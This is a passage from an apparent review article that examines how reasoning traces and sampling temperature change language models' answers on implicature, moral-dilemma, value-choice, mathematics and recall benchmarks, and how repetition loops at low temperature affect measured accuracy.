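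Sampling at temperature T divides the scores by T, which also divides L by T. If L = −1.17, and counting only the two options, the pragmatic answer has a probability of 24% at T = 1, 12% at T = 0.6 and zero under greedy decoding. Temperature cannot change the sign of L for a fixed trace, so only a different trace can change which answer the model favours.

Sampled answers and log-odds don't always match. Kou and colleagues also tested adjectives such as "good", which can suggest "not excellent". After 32 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B's share of pragmatic answers on these items rose to about 44%, but its average L only rose from −2.13 to −1.17, which still favours the literal reading. Many of this model's answers from shortened traces were unreadable, which may partly explain the mismatch.

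### Most models became more literal

With natural thinking, 30 of the 40 open models became significantly more literal on "some", "or" or both, and the shift remained after checks on the answer format. Four moved the other way, five showed no significant change, and one shifted only in the yes/no format. If thinking had no effect, about two of the 40 would show a significant literal shift by chance.

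The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of pragmatic answers for some of the models. The last column is accuracy on indirect answers, where the intended meaning is the correct one.

| | "Some" | "Or" | Adjective scales | Indirect answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +5.5 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +4.0 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +7.5 | +6.2 |
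| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 | +41.7 | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | +20.8 | +2.5 |

The figures for the Qwen models come from only about 30 sentences per word, but larger sets of 300 gave similar results. Qwen3-32B fell by 55.6 points on "some" and 52.7 on "or".

Most of the gains on indirect answers in the table are too small to distinguish from zero. The benefit is clearer on other datasets. Thinking raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B by 17.5 points on Circa, a collection of indirect answers. In one Circa item, someone who is thinking of changing jobs is asked "Do you want a new challenge?" and replies that work has been boring. Thinking also raised the same model's accuracy by 10.7 points on figurative language and 22.2 on presuppositions, which are the background assumptions of a sentence. Kou and colleagues ran 14 models on Circa and on a set of naturally occurring presuppositions,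 and none did significantly worse on either with thinking.

A plausible reason for the difference is that the literal meaning of "some" already gives the model a usable answer, while "I've been bored at work" contains no literal "yes" or "no", so the model has to work out what the speaker meant.

DeepSeek-V4 is the clearest exception to the shift toward literal readings. Thinking made V4-Pro 8.9 points more pragmatic on "some" and V4-Flash 16.9 points more pragmatic. But Kou and colleagues tested these two models only with yes/no questions, where a model can appear more pragmatic just by answering "yes" more often.

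They used three checks for this problem on GPT-5 and two Claude models. One removed the speaker's sentence and counted how often the model still said "yes". Another reworded the question so that "no" was the pragmatic answer. The third replaced "yes" and "no" with three options: the second sentence must be true if the first is, it may be true or false, or it must be false. These are the changes in points from the least to the most thinking, averaged over "some", "or" and words like "may":

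| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pragmatic, yes/no question | −15.2 | +19.2 | +10.8 |
| Pragmatic, reworded question | −3.4 | −13.0 | +5.0 |
| Pragmatic, three options | −8.8 | −9.7 | −1.3 |
| "Yes" without the speaker's sentence | +26.9 | +7.9 | +3.9 |

GPT-5 became more inclined to answer "yes", which should have made it look more pragmatic, but its pragmatic share fell, so its shift towards literal readings is fairly convincing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked much more pragmatic in the original format and less pragmatic in the other two, so much of its rise was probably a shift towards "yes". Claude Opus 4.8 became slightly more pragmatic under both wordings but not with three options.

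Even for Qwen3-8B, one of the main examples of the literal shift, the result depends partly on the wording. When "no" was the pragmatic answer, thinking raised the model's share of pragmatic answers by 22.7 points from close to zero. Some of its apparent literalness is therefore a shift towards "no". With three options, its share of pragmatic answers on "some" still fell by 34 points.

In the three-option prompt behind that last result, the model has to assume that the first sentence is true and judge whether the second one follows. This is close to a logic question, and "may be true or false" is arguably the right answer to it. The format removes the bias towards "yes" or "no", but it also makes the literal reading easier to defend.

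### How the reading changes along a trace

To find where in the trace the change happens, Kou and colleagues cut traces short at successive points, closed the reasoning section and made the model answer. Other researchers have used this method to find when a model settles on an answer. For "some", Qwen3-8B gave pragmatic answers 35.8% of the time with an empty trace, close to the 38.8% with thinking switched off. The share rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens and fell to 1.1% by the end of the trace.

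A test that allowed only a little thinking would have led to the opposite conclusion from one that let the model finish. When Kou and colleagues capped new reasoning traces at 128 tokens and added a phrase about limited time, the pragmatic share was 37.2 points higher than without thinking. It was 5.1 points higher with a cap of 512 tokens and 21.8 points lower with a cap of 1,024.

In 67.4% of the Qwen3-8B traces on "some", the model gave a pragmatic answer at one or more of the early cuts and a literal answer at the end. This probably overstates how often the model changed its preference, because it had up to eight chances to give a pragmatic answer, and a single one sampled by chance was enough to count. Larger models don't always show the early rise in pragmatic answers. Qwen3-32B was already 17.2 points less pragmatic after 128 tokens and 56.7 points less by the end.

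The results for Qwen3-32B rule out the simple explanation that thinking only sharpened the direct answer. In one run, the model gave the pragmatic answer to "some" 65.4% of the time without thinking and 15.4% with it. To reach 65.4%, it must have favoured the pragmatic answer on at least 31% of the items, because it could have given that answer at most half the time on each of the others. Sharpening would have kept the pragmatic answer on all the items where the model favoured it, so the share with thinking would have been at least 31%. Thinking must therefore have reversed the model's preference on some items.

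The content of the reasoning trace also affects the answer. Kou and colleagues started some traces with a sentence about what the speaker intended to convey, and others with a sentence of the same length about careful reasoning or strict logic. Qwen3.5-9B chose the pragmatic reading of "some" 39.7% of the time without thinking and 1.3% with ordinary thinking. When its thinking started with the sentence about intention, it chose that reading 44.9% of the time, compared with 11.5% for careful reasoning and 5.1% for logic. The effect was smaller in Qwen3-8B, where the sentence about intention raised the rate from zero to 12.8%.

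The traces therefore seem to contain inference steps as defined earlier, because they lead to a conclusion that the direct answer did not favour, and changing their content changes the answer. The step itself is harder to identify. Words like "technically" came before the change in only 20.6% of the Qwen3-8B traces whose answer changed, and appeared in 39.1% of the traces whose answer did not change.

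In one example trace, the model judges whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. The reasoning starts from the fact that all elephants are mammals, which makes the sentence "technically correct", though it may not be the most precise description. It leans towards "yes" because the question asks for a good description, not the best one, but then starts to consider whether the answer is "no". Kou and colleagues cut the trace at that point and made the model answer, and the answer was "yes". The trace already contained the reason to prefer the pragmatic reading but had not yet settled whether that reason applied.

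None of this shows that the final answer is better. Another benchmark, ImplicatureX, tests whether a model recognises an implicature and whether it recognises that the speaker has cancelled one, as in "Some of the boys play, in fact all of them do." When Kou and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on it, thinking lowered recognition of intended implicatures like "not all" from 100% to 65.2%, but raised recognition of cancellations from 46.4% to 94.2%.

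Kou and colleagues list several other limits. All the main results use forced choices, because automatic graders didn't agree well enough with people about free-form answers. Many of the open models have no setting to turn reasoning off, and their baseline was an empty reasoning section that they weren't trained on. Some preregistered predictions also failed. For example, the researchers predicted that Qwen3-14B would show the literal shift across all its pooled items of this type, but the change was only 0.5 points.

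Training can also change a model's direct answers, so they are not a neutral baseline. Without thinking, the base version of OLMo-3, an open model, chose the pragmatic reading of "some" 75.6% of the time, but this fell to 39.7% after training on example traces. In Tülu-3, another model family, training on preferences between answers produced a similar drop. If thinking makes little difference to a model trained this way, the reason may be that its direct answers have already become literal.

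### Moral verdicts

Moral dilemmas raise the same problem, and early comparisons between models seemed to show a large effect of reasoning. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that the reasoning model o1-mini endorsed sacrificing one person to save five, the utilitarian answer, more often than GPT-4o did. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the comparison with four OpenAI models and several wordings.

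In the trolley problem, pulling a lever sends a runaway trolley towards one person instead of five. With the original prompt, "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o said "yes" only 14% of the time, but 69% of its replies were refusals or gave no clear answer. When the prompt described the situation in full, or asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, GPT-4o said "yes" 99–100% of the time, about as often as the reasoning models. Its low rate with the original prompt was therefore mostly due to how often it gave no clear answer, rather than to a different moral judgement.

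On the footbridge problem, where saving five people requires pushing someone to their death, the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models depended on the wording. With a full description, the reasoning models o3-mini and o3 endorsed pushing 71% and 43% of the time, while neither non-reasoning model ever did. With the original wording, o3-mini usually refused to answer and endorsed pushing only 2% of the time. When asked whether pushing was permissible, the non-reasoning GPT-4o-mini said "yes" 92% of the time and o3 only 9%. The models were also trained separately, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

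Madur (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* Five models judged 100 scenarios with thinking on and off, three times in each mode. The scenarios included trolley problems, harmless violations of taboos, and dilemmas about pandemic triage and autonomous weapons. The prompt called for a verdict followed by a short explanation, so the thinking-off verdicts were probably close to direct answers. Gemini is an exception because its lowest setting still allowed minimal thinking.

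Since the scenarios had no correct answers, Madur measured how far the models agreed with each other. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Alpha was 0.781 without thinking and 0.789 with it, which is no meaningful difference.

Agreement rose more on the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without thinking. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, an average of 5.4 agreed on these scenarios without thinking and 6.7 agreed with it. Alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23. The models had been unanimous on the other 79 scenarios, but with thinking, four of these had a single dissenter. Across all 100 scenarios, the share of pairs that agreed rose only from about 90% to 91%.

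The convergence on disputed cases is weak evidence that reasoning helps models agree. The p-value of 0.026 is not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study, and the 95% interval for the change in alpha runs from −0.05 to 0.36. There is also a selection effect, because Madur chose the disputed scenarios based on the models' disagreement without thinking. Some of that disagreement may have been due to chance and would have shrunk in any second run. Any change in the unanimous scenarios could only reduce agreement. Running the thinking-off condition again would show how much of the convergence comes from selection.

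The models also differed enormously in how much they thought.

| | Reasoning tokens per reply | Verdicts changed by thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% |

Claude's reasoning averaged 33 tokens, or a sentence or two, so its result is weak evidence of what longer reasoning would do. The two models that reasoned the most also changed the most verdicts, but with only five models this could easily be a coincidence. Some changes may also be noise, since a model's three verdicts in the same mode disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios.

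Each model also labelled its answer with an ethical framework, such as utilitarian or deontological (based on duties and rules). Madur found that thinking changed this label on 9–19% of scenarios, more often than it changed the verdict. But the labels also varied more than the verdicts across repeated runs in the same mode, changing on 4–22 scenarios, so thinking probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

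The study doesn't test temperature. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen ran at temperature zero, while Claude and GPT-5.5 used their providers' default settings.

### Choosing between values

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested thinking and temperature separately. Its benchmark has 224 short scenarios, each with two legitimate courses of action that express opposing values. Half contrast obedience with personal freedom, and half contrast sacred with secular values. The score is the share of answers that choose one side, such as personal freedom. It shows which way a model leans, so 70% is neither better nor worse than 40%.

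Five models answered the scenarios with and without reasoning traces, and their choices matched in 90–97% of cases, depending on the model. Didenko and colleagues conclude that reasoning hardly changes the values a model expresses. That conclusion is reasonable for broad comparisons, but if 10% of a model's choices all changed in the same direction, its score would move by 10 points, and they don't report how far the scores moved. For comparison, changing the model's role in the scenario moved the average score by 22 points, from 57% when it acted as an agent to 80% when it judged someone else's behaviour.

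Eleven models also answered both at temperature zero and at the temperature their developers recommend. No model's score changed significantly on either value scale, and the ranking of the models stayed almost the same, with rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.99.

However, individual choices may have changed even though the scores were stable. Suppose a model chooses personal freedom with 70% probability on half of the scenarios and 30% on the other half. At T = 1 its expected score is 50%. Under greedy decoding it always chooses freedom on the first half and never on the second, so its score is still 50%, although its choices have become completely predictable. The significance test compared scores scenario by scenario, but it is designed to detect a consistent shift in one direction, so it could also miss changes that cancel out.

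Didenko and colleagues tested temperature and reasoning in separate conditions, so their results can't show whether reasoning would change more choices at one temperature than at another. They also used a single prompt template, and the trolley results show how much wording can matter.

### What accuracy can mean without an answer key

When both answers are defensible, the same change in a model's answers can count as a gain or a loss, depending on which answer is scored as correct. Kou and colleagues tried to counter the shift toward literal readings by using the model's answer after the first 128 tokens of its trace on questions about "some" and "or". On held-out questions of this kind, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 20.5% when the pragmatic reading was scored as correct. If the literal reading had been scored as correct, accuracy would have fallen from about 99% to 80%.

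One alternative is to add the missing facts so that people agree on the answer. Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios in which the speaker either had or had not checked every object before saying "some". A panel of annotators found "some" misleading in every scenario where the speaker had checked everything, and fine in all the others. A good listener should therefore respond differently to the two kinds of scenario. The responses of gpt-oss-120b differed by 84.0 points at low effort but by 62.5 points at high effort, while those of Qwen3-32B differed by only 4.2 points even with thinking. By this standard, extra reasoning made gpt-oss-120b worse at interpreting "some", though it is the only model with such a result.

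The reverse approach is to change a detail that should make no difference and check whether the answer stays the same. Madur used ten cases in three versions each, which differed in details such as a person's race or religion. Thinking reduced the number of cases with inconsistent verdicts from three to one for DeepSeek-V3.1, and from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. These numbers are tiny, and some of the details, such as criminal history, could be morally relevant, so a different verdict is not necessarily a mistake. When Madur reworded ten other cases without changing their meaning, Claude and DeepSeek were consistent on all ten without thinking and on nine with it.

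A third possibility is to treat disagreement between people as the thing to predict. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, did this for hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. If pᵢ is the share of people who apply a label to item i, and qᵢ is the share that the model predicts, the average error over N items is

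(1/N) Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

Suppose three out of five people call a message hateful. A model that predicts 60% has no error, while one that predicts 95% is off by 35 points. An answer key based on the majority would mark both correct.

When people disagreed about an item, reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series predicted the split in their answers better than ordinary chat models built on the same base models in only 18% of comparisons. But the ordinary models predicted it better with a chain of thought than without one in 70% of comparisons, so writing out reasoning probably did not cause the R1 models' poorer predictions. Ni and colleagues suggest the cause was training on problems with a single correct answer, which may teach a model to settle on one view, but the models' training also differed in other ways.

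They also compared asking a model for the predicted percentage directly with drawing ten answers at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7 and counting them. On the divisive items, asking directly was better in 98% of comparisons. The variation in a model's answers between runs is therefore a poor guide to how much people disagree.

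## Reasoning and direct answers across temperatures

Moderate changes in temperature made little difference to the judge models Li and colleagues tested, the value scores Didenko and colleagues measured, or the reasoning gains Ariel and colleagues found in competition mathematics. None of these experiments tested a reasoning model on a judgement task with and without thinking at several temperatures, so they can't show whether the gain from thinking on such tasks depends on temperature.

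Let R(T) be accuracy with a trace at temperature T, and D(T) accuracy with a direct answer. The reasoning gain at that temperature is

G(T) = R(T) − D(T),

and its change between temperatures of 0 and 1 is

G(1) − G(0) = [R(1) − R(0)] − [D(1) − D(0)].

To measure how the gain G changes with temperature, a study has to vary both temperature and reasoning. Varying only temperature measures one of the two brackets, and only switching reasoning on and off measures G at a single temperature. The study also needs many questions, because the random errors in four separate accuracies add up.

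### Multiple-choice questions before reasoning models

In 2024, prompting guides usually recommended low temperatures for factual questions and higher ones for creative writing, with little evidence for either. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024) tested nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 2, on 100 multiple-choice questions in law, medicine, science, mathematics and other subjects. None of the nine models was a reasoning model, but each was prompted to think step by step. Each model answered every question ten times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. Accuracy did not change significantly with temperature for any model.

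GPT-3.5 was also tested on the exam with four other prompts, including one that limited the response to the chosen option, so the experiment varied both reasoning and temperature for this model. The step-by-step prompt gave the highest accuracy, and temperature had no significant effect with either prompt up to 1. Above 1, GPT-3.5's step-by-step text quickly became incoherent, and its accuracy reached zero at about 1.6.

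The lack of a significant effect is weaker evidence than it seems. Renze and Guven used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which treats the scores at each temperature as if they came from different questions. Every temperature was tested on the same 100 questions, so the test counted the large differences between easy and hard questions as noise. If a model averages 60% and gets most questions either always right or always wrong, its average at one temperature has a standard error of about 5 points under this test. The averages at two temperatures would have to differ by roughly 14 points for the difference to be significant.

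The p-values show the same problem. If the samples had been independent and temperature had no effect, the p-values would have been spread evenly between 0 and 1, but seven of the nine were above 0.95. For most models, accuracy fell slightly as the temperature rose, and a test that paired the questions might have detected this.

Renze and Guven also tested GPT-3.5 with the step-by-step prompt on a longer exam of 1,000 questions, enough to reveal a difference of about 4 points. Temperature still had no significant effect overall (p = 0.40). Two of the ten subjects, LSAT analytical reasoning and SAT mathematics, showed significant differences. Renze and Guven attribute these to the model giving the same answer all ten times at temperature zero, which makes its score on each question all or nothing. The average over all questions stayed similar.

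A better reason to expect a small effect is that the accuracies for individual questions clustered near 0% and 100%, so the models gave nearly the same answer every time. Greedy decoding would therefore change few answers, unlike in the earlier example, where it raised accuracy from 52% to 60%.

Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, measured this certainty directly. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo answer 187 questions about causation and 250 about whether an argument is valid, and the models gave their answers without explaining them. In one argument, the premise is that no schoolmate of Sondra is a stepsister of Pricilla, and the conclusion is that anyone who is not a stepsister of Pricilla is a schoolmate of Sondra. The argument is invalid because someone could be neither.

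The models got 62–70% of these questions right, compared with 50% for guessing. Up to a temperature of 1, changing the temperature had a small effect on accuracy with no consistent direction, although answers varied more between runs at higher temperatures. In three of the four combinations of model and task, the median probability of the answer word was above 99.5%. At 99.5%, sampling at T = 1 gives a different answer once in 200 draws. For GPT-4o on the validity questions, the median was 93%, or a different answer once in 14 draws. Most of the wrong answers therefore had a high probability, and greedy decoding could not have corrected them.

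Despite those high probabilities, the answers were not stable in other ways. When Pawitan and Holmes followed up with "Please think again carefully", GPT-4-turbo changed 88% of its answers about validity, and its accuracy fell from 66% to 45%. They had told the models to be brief, so GPT-4-turbo probably wrote little reasoning before answering again.

They also tried Self-Discover, a method in which the model picks reasoning strategies from a list of 39, turns them into a plan and then follows it. Compared with direct answers, it raised accuracy on the validity questions from 66% to 74% for GPT-4-turbo and from 62% to 67% for GPT-4o. On the causal questions, the gains were 1 and 2 points. The largest gain is only about two standard errors. All the gains come from runs at temperature zero, the only temperature at which the study tested written reasoning. It tested direct answers at several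 temperatures.

### Grok-4.1 at four temperatures

Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, varied both prompting strategy and temperature. They tested xAI's reasoning model Grok-4.1 on 39 problems from AMO-Bench, a set of original problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The problems require the model to construct a mathematical solution rather than make a judgement.

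Reasoning was either on or off, and the temperature was 0, 0.4, 0.7 or 1. One prompt contained only the problem and the answer format, and the other added "Solve this step by step." Grok answered each problem once in each of the 16 combinations, for 624 answers in all.

Salah and Muneer emphasise the ratio of the two accuracies. With reasoning on, Grok was right 6.0 times as often as without it at T = 0, and 14.3 times as often at T = 1. They conclude that the benefit of reasoning grows sharply with temperature, because the trace keeps the model coherent while it explores more approaches. The last column of this table gives the difference between the accuracies instead of the ratio.

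| Temperature | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on | Ratio | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7 of 78 | 42 of 78 | 6.0 | 44.9 points |
| 0.4 | 6 of 78 | 44 of 78 | 7.3 | 48.7 points |
| 0.7 | 7 of 78 | 43 of 78 | 6.1 | 46.2 points |
| 1 | 3 of 78 | 43 of 78 | 14.3 | 51.3 points |

The ratio more than doubles between T = 0 and T = 1, but the gain rises by only 6.4 points. Accuracy with reasoning hardly changed, so the jump in the ratio comes almost entirely from four fewer correct answers with reasoning off. That count is so small that the ratio is very unstable. At T = 1, one more correct answer with reasoning off would have lowered the ratio to 10.8, and one fewer would have raised it to 21.5.

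The sampling error is easy to estimate. An accuracy p measured on n independent answers has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The accuracies are 9.0% ± 3.2 points (7 correct answers out of 78) and 3.8% ± 2.2 points (3 out of 78). They differ by 5.1 points, with a standard error of 3.9. By Fisher's exact test, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if temperature had no effect.

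The change in the gain depends on four accuracies, whose standard errors combine to about 8.9 points. The 95% interval around the 6.4-point increase runs from roughly −11 to +24 points, so the gain could have shrunk, stayed the same or grown a lot.

These errors are approximate because the 78 answers are not independent. They come from 39 problems with two prompts each, so each accuracy is less certain than the formula implies. But the same problems appear at every temperature, which makes comparisons between temperatures more precise. Results for each problem would show which effect is larger.

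The large gain from reasoning holds despite all of this. The smallest gain was 44.9 points, at T = 0. Even if the second prompt had added no information, leaving n at 39, its standard error would be about 9 points.

Salah and Muneer's results do not support their advice on prompts. They recommend the plain prompt at temperatures of 0.4 to 0.7, where Grok with reasoning got 23 problems right (59.0%), compared with 21 (53.8%) at T = 0. Over all four temperatures with reasoning on, Grok got 87 of 156 right with the plain prompt and 85 with the step-by-step prompt.

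Turning reasoning off may not have produced direct answers either. Half of the answers in that condition came from the step-by-step prompt, and neither prompt told the model not to reason in its visible reply. However, the one published reply to the step-by-step prompt gives its explanation after the answer, where it could not have helped. Manual review also raised the share of answers marked correct from the automatic checker's 22–24% to 29–32%, a larger change than any difference in overall accuracy between temperatures.

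### Programs, mathematics and factual recall

*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) used far more tests, though again not on judgement. The models had to write a program that simulates a mechanical system, such as a Newton's cradle with four spheres. A checker then compared the program's structure, parameters and computed motion with an expert's version. The main set had 50 tasks with 20 random variations each, or 1,000 tests per run.

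Six open-weight models ran at temperatures from 0 to 1 with reasoning off, except gpt-oss-20b, which always reasons a little and ran at low effort. Accuracy hardly changed for two Gemma 4 models. It fell for the other four as the temperature rose, most of all for Ministral 3, which dropped from 54% to 42%.

This decline is consistent with the flat results on multiple-choice questions, because a direct answer here is a program that often runs to several hundred tokens, and an unlikely draw at any point can break it. For a program of 500 tokens, one such break in every 2,000 draws would be enough to lower the success rate from 54% to 42%. A one-word verdict involves a single draw, so the decline is poor evidence that direct answers on judgement tasks get worse at higher temperatures.

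Only gpt-oss-20b was also tested over the same temperature range at a higher reasoning setting. Its success rate rose with temperature at medium effort but fell at low effort, so the extra reasoning helped more at high temperatures, as Salah and Muneer claimed for Grok. This is the only part of the study that varies reasoning and temperature separately, and it compares more reasoning with less, not reasoning with direct answers. Gerstmayr and colleagues describe the improvement at higher temperatures as common knowledge about reasoning models, but a single model is weak evidence for a general rule.

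Their main comparison of reasoning with no reasoning also changes the temperature, which was zero without reasoning and the default, usually around 1, with it.

| | No reasoning, T = 0 | Reasoning, default T | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 26B | 66.0% | 75.0% | +9.0 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.1% | 86.0% | +4.9 points |
| gpt-oss-20b (low, medium) | 67.6% | 76.0% | +8.4 points |
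| Qwen3.5 27B | 81.1% | 76.7% | −4.4 points |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 82.1% | 77.9% | −4.2 points |

This comparison is sensible for someone choosing a set-up, because each mode runs at the temperature where the researchers expected it to do best. The last column is close to R(1) − D(0), which combines the gain from reasoning with the effect of temperature on direct answers. For the Gemma models, D(0) is about the same as D(1), so the differences of 9.0 and 4.9 points are good estimates of the gain near T = 1.

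It is unclear why the Qwen models lost accuracy. One possible cause is the output limit of 7,680 tokens per reply with reasoning on. Qwen3.5 wrote about 9,700 tokens per test across two replies, so some of its reasoning traces may have reached the limit. However, Gerstmayr and colleagues monitored the limit and repeated tests when it had a significant effect.

In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested, on MATH-500, three small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points at a temperature of 0.6, and the gains were similar or larger under greedy decoding.

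| Greedy decoding | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Llama-8B | 77.5% | 94.1% | 16.6 points |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 84.8% | 95.4% | 10.6 points |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 86.8% | 95.6% | 8.8 points |

The researchers turned the reasoning off by inserting a finished reasoning section, but the prompt still asked the model to reason step by step. The gains therefore measure how much a separate reasoning trace adds when the model can already work through the problem in its ordinary reply. The gain over an answer given without any working could be much larger.

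Zhang and colleagues' figures also leave out unfinished and badly formatted replies, and cover only questions with a usable reply in both modes. At a temperature of 0.6, R1-Llama-8B hit the 10,000-token limit on 88 of the 500 questions when it reasoned and on at most 10 when it did not. The comparison for this model used 355 questions. If unfinished replies had counted as wrong, its accuracy with reasoning on all 500 could not have exceeded 82.4%. The researchers don't give these counts for greedy decoding, where unfinished replies may be more common.

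The most precise comparison of two temperatures comes from Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. They wrote 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree. For example, some sources say Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910 and others say 27 August, and a complete answer has to mention both. Four open-weight models answered every question at T = 0 and T = 1, with everything else, including the reasoning setting, unchanged.

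The largest change in the share of complete answers was 0.46 points, or five questions, for Gemma 4 31B. No model's change was significant under McNemar's test (all p ≥ 0.53). This experiment varies only temperature and tests factual recall, but it shows that R(1) − R(0) can be very close to zero.

Pan and colleagues tested reasoning separately and found that it had a much larger effect than temperature. For GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning raised the share of complete answers by 12.9 points, while the change in temperature moved it by 0.2. The Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more gained between 0.7 and 4.4 points from reasoning, and the two smallest lost about half a point. In one case, the 4-billion-parameter model gave both reported dates for Marilyn Monroe's death without thinking, but its answer with thinking gave only 5 August and claimed that no reputable source had another date.

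### Repetition loops at temperature zero

Temperature zero can also lower accuracy with a trace for a reason unrelated to how well the model reasons, which is that the trace may never end. Arthur's warning about loops at low temperatures draws on work by Pipis and colleagues (2025), *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*

Under greedy decoding, the same text always leads to the same next token. Suppose a model has just checked a calculation, and the most probable continuation is to check it again. After the second check, the recent text is much the same as before, so the most probable continuation is likely to be a third check. Sampling gives the model a chance to leave this loop after each check.

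For example, suppose that after each check the model always assigns a 60% probability to checking again and 40% to moving on.

| Temperature | Chance of one more check | Chance of still checking after ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 66.3% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 0.6% |

Most of the benefit comes well before T = 1, which fits the temperatures developers recommend. Salah and Muneer report that the documentation for DeepSeek-R1 suggests 0.5 to 0.7 to prevent endless repetition. In a real trace, each repetition could also make the next one more probable, so the model would become less likely to leave the loop the longer it lasted.

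In Arthur's experiment, three reasoning models did a judgement task, the 160 questions about which event better explains how a story ends. They answered each question once at temperature zero (greedy decoding), and then 10 or 25 times at the temperature their developers recommend. Extremely long traces were more common under greedy decoding, and some of them were extended loops. For GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation of trace length across the questions was 2,801 tokens under greedy decoding and 224 at T = 1.

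The second figure seems to describe averages over 25 runs. Averaging that many runs can shrink the spread by a factor of five at most, but here the spread shrank by a factor of more than twelve, so greedy decoding must have made this model's trace lengths more erratic. Averaging could fully explain the smaller differences for DeepSeek-R1 (759 and 613 tokens) and Qwen3-32B (558 and 342).

Reasoning was on in all of these runs, so only temperature varied, and Arthur does not give the models' accuracy at each setting. The closest measure is how well a model's right and wrong answers matched how difficult people found the questions. For GPT-OSS-20B, this correlation was 0.42 at T = 0 and 0.51 at T = 1, where the answer was a majority vote over the 25 runs. For DeepSeek-R1, it was slightly higher at T = 0 (0.53) than at the recommended 0.6 (0.51).

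Models degraded by heavy compression show more clearly how much loops can reduce accuracy. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) compressed two Qwen3 models by storing most of their weights with 2 bits each instead of 16. The compressed models often fell into loops, even at the recommended temperature of 0.6. Accuracy fell more on benchmarks where loops increased more, with a correlation of −0.85 across combinations of model and benchmark.

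A model can get stuck in two kinds of loop. In a path-finding failure, it starts repeating itself before reaching an answer. In a commitment failure, it has written an answer but keeps checking and restating it until it runs out of tokens. An evaluator who scores only finished replies as correct would mark both as wrong, although the answer in a commitment failure may be right.

On MATH-500, the compressed Qwen3-8B scored 17.2%. Its accuracy rose to 74.2% when a program detected loops and either accepted an earlier answer or passed the problem to the uncompressed model. Some of that increase comes from the uncompressed model, so it overstates how much accuracy the compressed model lost to loops. The compressed 8B model also looped frequently on PIQA and WinoGrande, where each question has two options. The compressed Qwen3-32B looped mostly on harder problems.

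Raising the token limit does not help a reasoning trace that is stuck in a loop. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the uncompressed Qwen3-32B became more accurate as the limit rose from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, while the compressed version wrote much longer traces with almost no improvement in accuracy. An evaluator with many unfinished traces can test for loops by raising the limit. If accuracy improves, the traces were still making progress.

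To see how loops affect the measured gain, let f(T) be the share of traces that finish and a(T) the accuracy of the finished ones. If unfinished traces count as wrong, then

R(T) = f(T) · a(T).

Suppose that 90% of reasoning traces finish at T = 0 and 99% at T = 0.6, that finished traces give the right answer 80% of the time at both temperatures, and that unfinished traces count as wrong. Accuracy with reasoning is then 72.0% at T = 0 and 79.2% at T = 0.6. If direct answers are right 70% of the time at both temperatures, the gain from reasoning rises from 2.0 to 9.2 points, even though finished traces are no more accurate. In this example, an evaluator who tested only at T = 0 would miss most of the gain available at T = 0.6.

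Zhang and colleagues' results estimate a(T), because they discarded unfinished traces. This keeps loops from lowering the score but probably overstates the model's accuracy, since the questions it fails to finish tend to be harder. Ariel and colleagues counted unfinished traces as wrong, which is why one Qwen model scored so poorly on GSM8K with its reasoning mode on. Gong and colleagues' theory-of-mind experiments used temperature zero and a low token limit, so loops may have contributed to some of the losses there.

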